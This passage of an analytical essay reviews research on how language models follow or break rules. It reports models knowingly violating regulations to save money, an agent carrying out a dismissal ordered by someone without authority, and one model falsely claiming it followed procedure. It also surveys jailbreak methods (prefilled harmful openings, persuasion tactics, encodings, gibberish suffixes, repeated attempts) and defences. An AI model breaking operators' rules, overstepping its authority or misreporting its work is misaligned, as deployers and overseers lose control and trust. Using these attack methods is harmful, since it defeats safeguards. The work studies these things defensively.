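The models rarely overlooked the regulation. Of the 6,743 choices that the researchers counted as violations, 96% came with an explanation that mentioned the regulation, the audits or the fine. The share that mentioned none of these ranged from 1.6% for Llama 4 Maverick to 7.4% for Mistral Small, which was one of the more compliant models. Often the model acknowledged the rule and then argued that the saving was worth the risk. Gemini 3 Flash classified the explanations, and two models from other developers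 largely agreed with it on a sample. The explanations were part of the reply to the employee, so most of these violations were open, unlike those of the coding models that disguised a workaround for a faulty test.

### Which instruction should win

Developers try to settle such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources that can give a model instructions. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks the developer's instructions above the user's. Under that ranking, the regulation in the purchasing assistant's system prompt should have outranked an employee's deadline. The ranking doesn't settle the conflict when the pressure comes from the board's policy, because that policy was in the system prompt too.

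In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow the system prompt over the user when the two conflict. They added pairs of incompatible instructions to 100 writing tasks. For example, the system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. The six models, all from 2024, obeyed a single instruction 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When two instructions conflicted, they followed the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average.

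The models' own habits often determined which instruction they followed. When the prompt gave neither instruction priority, all six models favoured lower-case letters over capitals and answers of at least ten sentences over answers of fewer than five. They differed on word count, with Qwen strongly favouring fewer than 50 words and Llama 3.1 8B at least 300. The models seldom mentioned the conflict, at rates from almost zero to about 20%.

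Spelling out the priority helped a great deal. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the correct instruction.

| Model | One instruction, no conflict | Conflict, system prompt should win | Conflict, with both instructions labelled and the priority stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 75.8 |
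| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 71.4 |

The larger models could evidently follow a ranking of instructions when the prompt explained it, but they did not reliably infer one from an instruction's position in the system prompt. Siding with the user may also be sensible on matters such as length. An operator who asks for ten sentences will probably not mind if a customer wants five, whereas a company cannot let its staff waive the law.

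Later work suggests that models still differ on this point. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that eight models fell into three groups. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and the source of an instruction made no difference to the rest. Among the Gemma 4 models, larger ones gave more weight to the system prompt.

The same study examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which usually followed the user when the user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt. The activations nevertheless indicated which instruction the model would follow. Altering them raised the share of answers that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%, though the researchers tried this on only four conflicts.

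*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) compared the system prompt's influence on Llama 3.1 8B with that of social cues, such as a claim that over 90% of professionals follow a certain instruction. Zeng measured how strongly each of two conflicting instructions pushed the model towards the first token of its answer. The instruction with majority support pushed at least as hard as the conflicting one in 71% of prompts, while an instruction in the system prompt did so in only 6.5%. This measure is rough, because the length of an answer is hard to predict from its first token, but the result fits the strong effect of the campaigners on the purchasing assistants.

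### The text of the law and the company handbook

The Aithos Foundation tested whether companies that deploy a model could solve this problem by giving it more of the law to read. The test used LARA, a set of ten simulated business scenarios in which a model acts as an agent with tools for sending emails, managing customer records and making phone calls. Each scenario included an instruction that the agent could follow only by breaking the EU's AI Act or its data protection law. In one, a busy executive told the agent to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it was an AI.

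In a follow-up, *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), the foundation told the models to obey EU law and gave them the relevant legal text and worked examples of the breaches to avoid, including the patterns of the test scenarios. Average compliance rose only from 31% to 44%. The best model reached about 70%, and no open-weight model exceeded 39%. AI judges scored the runs, and the researchers checked the legal verdicts with a compliance lawyer.

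Commenters on the post objected that the title is misleading, because the agents did not break the law on their own initiative. The deployer told them both to obey the law and to do something illegal. One commenter replied that this is realistic, since a legal department might write the first instruction and a marketing department the second. The objection is a fair criticism of the title, but it does not explain the result, because any employee would understand that an order to obey the law normally limits every other order.

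The foundation also compared the agents' behaviour with their developers' usage policies. Violations ranged from 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. They were least frequent for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the only developers that publish commitments about how the model itself should behave. Training a model on a rule may therefore work better than putting the rule in its prompt. This is only a hint, because the policies differ in strictness and no lawyer checked these scores.

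Long rulebooks add another difficulty. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave models 65 office tasks in fictional companies, such as dealing with the day's emails. Each task came with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages that experts had adapted from real policies. The researchers changed details such as spending limits and the names of people with authority from task to task, so a model could not rely on a handbook it had seen before. A program made 824 checks across the tasks, over a quarter of them for forbidden actions.

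In July 2026, the best of 30 model set-ups was Claude Fable 5 with maximum reasoning, which passed every check in 36.2% of attempts. The best model from another developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 23.5%. These scores understate how often models pass individual checks, because one mistake fails the whole task. There were about 13 checks per task, so a model with an independent 92% chance of passing each one would complete only about a third of the tasks (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34). When Panavas and colleagues allowed one failed check, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9% to about 46%. But the failed check was often an important one, such as getting approval before acting.

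Some failures resemble those of the purchasing assistants. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them ordered a dismissal by email, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it looked for written permission from the two people, found none and went ahead.

Other failures look more like ordinary carelessness. Claude Opus 4.8 found that a junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense, then confused the analyst with the financial controller and let the expense through. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request that relied on a lab result one day too old. It had never opened the result but reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Nearly every failed run ended with a similar claim, whereas the purchasing assistants usually mentioned the rule they were breaking.

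More reasoning did not reliably help. A higher reasoning setting raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 3 points, made no difference to GPT-5.5 and lowered GLM 5.2's score by 2.7 points. Panavas and colleagues therefore favour enforcing the most important rules outside the model, with a program that checks each action against the policy before it takes effect.

### Weak commitment or conflicting aims

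One possible explanation is that models are only weakly committed to rules, so almost any competing consideration outweighs them. Okamoto and colleagues instead suggest that training gives models two aims, respecting rules and doing what the user wants, and that the situation determines which one they act on.

Weak commitment to the rule fits the behavior of GLM 4.7 Flash quite well. The model did not always obey the strict wording even when there was no fine, and the added instruction to follow the law raised its compliance under pressure from employees by only 7 percentage points on average. Weak commitment does not fit the ten models that spent an extra $2,400 in every run because of one sentence from the legal department, or Grok, whose compliance rose by 76 points with the added instruction.

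If two aims conflict, strengthening either one should change the outcome, and it usually did. Deadlines and managers reduced compliance, while legal text and a stated priority increased it. Conflicting aims might also explain why some models refuse to spend a cent over a friend's limit while others break a law to save $2,400. In both cases, the models gave most weight to what the person they were helping had asked for, and the spending limit came from that person but the law did not.

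However, the idea of conflicting aims can describe almost any result. It also implies that the small fine should not have reduced compliance, because a fine gives a model one more reason to obey. The idea can explain Gemini's behaviour only if the fine, or the news of weak enforcement, also changed how the model understood the rule.

Developers' descriptions of how they trained the twelve models did not predict which ones would comply, though such descriptions leave out a lot. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers. When the system prompt conflicted with the user's instructions, these judges tended to prefer answers that followed the user and broke the system prompt. On one set of examples with frequent conflicts, most of the judges did worse than random guessing. Developers who use such judges in preference training may be teaching models to follow the user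 over the system prompt.

To test directly whether conflicting aims cause the violations, researchers could train one copy of a model further on pleasing users and another on obeying operators' rules, then give both the toner request with a deadline. If conflicting aims are the cause, the first copy should break the rule more often. Neither explanation covers the out-of-date lab result or the confusion over the analyst, where the model seems to have missed or lost track of a fact.

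It is also unclear whether people would do better, because none of the studies of models gave people the same tasks. The day-care study did observe people, but in a very different situation. Employees also break rules to save money or meet a deadline. To compare them with models, researchers could send the toner request to a few hundred purchasing staff, with the same fines and deadline, and count "ask the legal department" as an acceptable answer for both.

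## What jailbreaks show about rule-following

Some jailbreaks work on language models much as a con artist's tricks work on people, while others would have no effect on a person. The toner and handbook experiments used ordinary pressures, and nobody was trying to defeat the model's rules. A jailbreaker deliberately tries to defeat a rule, usually one from safety training, such as a ban on helping people make weapons.

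### Two causes proposed in 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks succeed, and later researchers still build on both.

One reason jailbreaks work is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these objectives conflict. For example, some attacks require a form of answer that rules out an ordinary refusal, so the model has to either disobey a harmless-looking instruction or help with the harmful request. When Wei and colleagues reversed these requirements to test whether they mattered, the attack failed on every request.

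The other is mismatched generalization, which means that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. Pretraining text includes rare languages, codes and data formats, while safety training probably consists mostly of requests in ordinary language. A model may therefore be able to answer a harmful request in one of these rarer forms without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests the researchers had adapted from the developers' own safety tests. Those models are long out of date, and the researchers counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a success without checking its accuracy.

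Both causes are still hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the specific reasons for particular failures as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining several techniques provide support for the mismatched generalization hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model may resist each technique separately but fail when the combination is too far from anything in its safety training.

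### Refusals that depend on the first words

Safety training may also affect mainly the beginning of an answer. A model writes one token at a time, so

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the chance of a harmful opening. Suppose that chance falls from 80% to 0.1%, while the chance of continuing after such an opening stays at 90%. The model will then give a harmful answer to fewer than one request in a thousand. But if something makes it produce a harmful opening, it will still continue 90% of the time.

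*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that Llama 2 and Gemma were not far from this extreme. The paper compared the token probabilities of each safety-trained model with those of its pretrained version, using harmful answers to 330 requests. The probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than later. When Llama 2's chat version answered the requests itself, it opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time.

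They also tested a version of Llama 2 that had only been through pretraining. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model then looked fairly safe without any training to refuse, because it had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing.

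The chat version had the opposite weakness. It produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when it had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it had to continue from the first 40. By contrast, an employee who finds the first line of a fraudulent letter on their screen is under no pressure to finish it.

Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. People who write training answers do not naturally start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the examples rarely show the model how to turn back. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once a refusal has begun, the rest is easy to predict, so training on the later words changes the model little. It also argues that attackers can redirect an answer partway through, which would mean that protecting the opening is not enough.

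Several groups have since tried to train models to refuse even after they have begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples of answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Harmful continuations after five harmful tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. But *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that this training mostly moved the weakness further into the answer. A Gemma 2 model with the same kind of training refused in only 47–61% of cases after 500 harmful tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, refused in fewer than 25% of cases after 100.

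Zhang and colleagues instead interrupted the answer at intervals by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn, where the model has learned to refuse. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. In open models, a simple classifier applied to the activations at the inserted marker distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy.

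They conclude that models inherently know when they are producing something harmful. The classifier alone does not establish this, because it may have detected only the topic of the conversation. The renewed refusals are better evidence, since the models changed course without any new information about the request. Whatever the models had registered about the harmful text, they kept writing it until they were interrupted.

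More recent methods change the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training examples in a planned order suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the request before deciding, so that its decision no longer depends on a stock opening. These methods may not be enough if refusal also depends on a few small parts of the network, as research cited in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) suggests.

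### Persuasion that also works on people

Con artists pretend to be in charge, say that everyone else has agreed, or ask for a small favour before a large one. The review *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* lists authority, social proof and commitment among the weaknesses that criminals exploit to deceive people online.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested whether such tactics also work on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. The tactics came from the research of Robert Cialdini, a psychologist and one of the paper's co-authors. The models received requests for help in making one of six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, the researchers wrote one version of the request that used it and a control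 version with similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran every combination 500 times:

3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 = 126,000 conversations

The models complied in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of those that used persuasion.

| Principle | What it relies on | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Having already agreed to something similar | 47% | 83% |
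| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | An expert or official | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A limited opportunity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise or similarity | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Because the controls were matched, this is good evidence that the social content of a request affects whether models from three different developers comply.

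However, the researchers chose substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused. The 35.3% rate is therefore not typical of dangerous requests, and the experiment does not show whether persuasion would weaken a rule that models almost never break. Some of the tactics also give weak evidence that a request is legitimate. For example, an expert is more likely than a stranger to have a proper reason for asking, although a model can't check who is typing.

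The experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show whether models are easier to persuade than people. It also does not show whether persuasion works on both for the same reason. A person who has granted a small favour may grant a larger one to avoid seeming inconsistent, while a model that has just answered a related question may only be continuing in the same way, as Llama 2 did when someone else had started its answer. Meincke and colleagues say they do not know for certain, but they think the most plausible explanation is that models learn people's responses to social cues from human text, and that training on human feedback strengthens those responses.

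Reasoning may have helped the models resist persuasion, but it did not make them immune. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before answering, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The comparison is uneven because the earlier experiment used a milder request, which was to insult the user. The newer models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them. People also become harder to persuade once they notice a tactic.

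Text that a model reads can persuade it, just as its user can. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026), hidden persuasive text on web pages diverted agents from their tasks in 25% of tests on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Appeals to unity accounted for the fewest successful attacks, although they had the second-largest effect in Meincke and colleagues' experiment. Which tactic works best probably depends on how it is worded, as Meincke and colleagues warn.

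### Attacks that would not work on a person

Other kinds of jailbreak have a weaker human counterpart or none.

| Kind of jailbreak | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|
| Authority, social proof, flattery or a small first favour | Ordinary fraud and salesmanship |
| An innocent purpose that is false | Lying to a pharmacist about what a drug is for |
| Demands about the form of the answer | Weak, because a person can ignore the form and say no |
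| Supplying the beginning of the answer | None clear |
| An unusual encoding | None clear |
| A meaningless string of characters | None clear |

A model may decode an encoded request well enough to answer it in detail and still not refuse. A person who understood the message that well would also know what it was asking for. A guard who fails to stop a plot because he doesn't know the plotters' language is not a close comparison, since he couldn't help them with their plan either.

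Adding a meaningless string of characters to a request can make a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. Computer programs find these strings by searching through combinations of characters. People have quirks of perception too, such as optical illusions, but no known string of gibberish makes a pharmacist hand over a drug they would otherwise refuse to supply. In interviews for *Summon a demon and bind it*, red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, described their methods. The paper notes that some of their commands are ones "that one would not give to a human".

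According to Qi and colleagues, programs that search for these strings usually aim only to make a compliant opening more likely. If so, the strings should work less often on a model that can still refuse after such an opening. Training Llama 2 to do this cut their success rate from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. Refusals that depend on the opening therefore explain a good part of this weakness, but not all of it.

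These attacks are the best candidates for a difference in kind, but some of them are becoming less effective. AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful aims and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked. Most successful attacks adapted to the model's earlier responses. The failure to recognise disguised requests now looks more like a training gap that developers can close than a permanent feature of language models.

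### Asking again

An attacker can also try many times. Unless a provider carries over information from earlier conversations, each new one begins with the model in the same state. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and about a 99% chance in 500. To keep the attacker's overall chance below 1% over 500 attempts, a developer would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.002%. A model that follows a rule 99% of the time may therefore be reliable enough for ordinary users but offer little protection against an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

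When Qi and colleagues had Llama 2 answer each request repeatedly, varying settings such as the temperature, it produced harmful content for 54.9% of one set of requests and 84.3% of another.

However, the formula assumes that attempts are independent, and this assumption can fail badly. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one of these requests at random then has a 1% chance of success, however many times they repeat it. Repetition is also useless if the model gives the same answer every time, as it nearly does at a temperature close to zero. Real cases probably lie between these extremes and full independence, so the formula tends to overstate how much repetition helps when requests differ in difficulty.

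A pharmacist who hears the same improper request a hundred times remembers the earlier ones and usually becomes more suspicious, although persistence sometimes wears people down. An attacker who visits a hundred pharmacies is closer to one who opens a hundred conversations with a model. But pharmacists differ from one another and can warn colleagues, and each visit takes time and risks arrest.

Providers can partly make up for the model's lack of memory by looking for repeated attempts and banning the people who make them. If a provider blocked an account after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding in the 1% example would fall to about 18%, at least until they opened another account. This protection is lost when people download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

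### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Developers now combine several defences. Some train models to reason about written safety rules before answering, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. Others add classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and can block a harmful request or answer. Anthropic's version is called Constitutional Classifiers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has examined how much difference such measures make. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. Expert testers searched each system for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. They found one in the earlier system in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. For the later system, they needed more than seven hours and a new attack.

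The testers still succeeded, and AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about these findings, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies put the most effort into preventing the harms they fear most, so a model may seem very firm or very weak depending on which rule a tester tries.

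In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. These findings don't show that an ordinary user could do the same, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. A jailbroken model's answers may also be inaccurate or useless.

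Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023 that making models larger would not solve the problem, and AISI's data support that prediction. Models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the improvements mainly to the money and effort that companies put into defences. Greater ability can even help an attacker if the model can process a language or code that the classifier guarding it cannot.

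### Whether a filter gives a model self-control

Suppose a model writes a forbidden answer and a separate classifier deletes it before the user sees it. The system as a whole has kept the rule, but the model broke it by writing the answer. The model is like the old van that stays under the speed limit only because its engine is too weak to exceed it.

People also rely on outside barriers, and we often count this as self-control. Someone trying to stop gambling may ask a casino to ban them, and someone trying to work may leave their phone in another room. In both cases, the person foresees a temptation and sets up the barrier to serve their own aim. A developer who adds a classifier is more like a parent who locks away the biscuits, which may make the child eat fewer but relies on the parent's foresight rather than the child's.

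A model could come closer to the human case by arranging a barrier itself. For example, an agent might ask its operator to remove its permission to make payments before it opens emails from strangers. If it did this because of a standing aim to avoid fraud, rather than because the prompt told it to, it would meet the behavioural definition of self-control when it made the request.

Zhang and colleagues' methods fall between a model's own restraint and a filter. When an outside program interrupts an answer and the model refuses to go on, the model stops itself, but only because the program made it pause. The interruption is similar to a friend saying "think about what you're doing." In another version, a classifier reads the model's activations and halts the answer without the model having to refuse.

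Tests of commercial systems usually measure the model and its filters together. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours shows that the later system was harder to break, but not how much of the improvement came from the model following its rules better. That matters for comparing models with people, although it makes no difference to someone worried about weapons which part of a system blocks an answer.

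### Whether a breakable rule is still a rule

A model that users can jailbreak may still follow its rules. Rule-following requires behaviour that depends on the rule, but that dependence needn't hold under every pressure. A bank clerk who has refused unauthorised transfers for 20 years may make one because a fraudster convincingly imitates a director, or because a robber has a gun. We don't conclude that the clerk never followed the bank's policy. Some people argue that if users can jailbreak a model, it never followed its rules, but the same reasoning would show that hardly anyone follows rules.

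The reason a rule was broken is more informative than the violation itself. The fraudster succeeds because the policy allows transfers authorised by a director, and the clerk believes that a director authorised this one. The policy still guides the clerk, who would refuse the transfer without the false authorisation. A model that releases information because a user falsely claims to be a doctor may likewise be applying a rule that makes an exception for doctors, but be mistaken about the facts. A threatened clerk, by contrast, knows that the transfer is forbidden but has a stronger reason to make it.

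Jailbreaks that use encodings or meaningless strings are stronger evidence against the claim that a model follows its rule, because they don't change whether the request is forbidden. If a refusal disappears when only the spelling of a request changes, it depended at least partly on the spelling. The model may be following a narrower rule than its developers intended, or it may have a habit that fits the rule only in some cases, like a doorman who checks tickets at the front entrance but not at the side.

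Even then, a model can fail at two different points. Research cited in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* suggests that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. An unusual encoding might hide the harm, in which case the model resembles a deceived person. Or the model might detect the harm and continue anyway, as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest it can once it has begun a harmful answer. The second failure is harder to excuse as a mistake of fact, because the model would be like a clerk who realises halfway through a transfer that the caller is a fraudster and still completes it.

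The strongest evidence against rule-following comes from an older experiment that did not use a jailbreak. Pretrained Llama 2 stopped giving most of its harmful answers when researchers began its answers with a few words of refusal, so a model can appear to follow a rule it was never trained to follow. Much of the apparent obedience of chat models from that period was probably a habit of starting answers in a certain way. Newer models that also refuse disguised requests provide better evidence that their refusals depend on what the user is asking for.

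The absence of a successful jailbreak doesn't show that a model follows rules either. An excellent filter may be blocking the attacks, or attackers may not have tried very hard.
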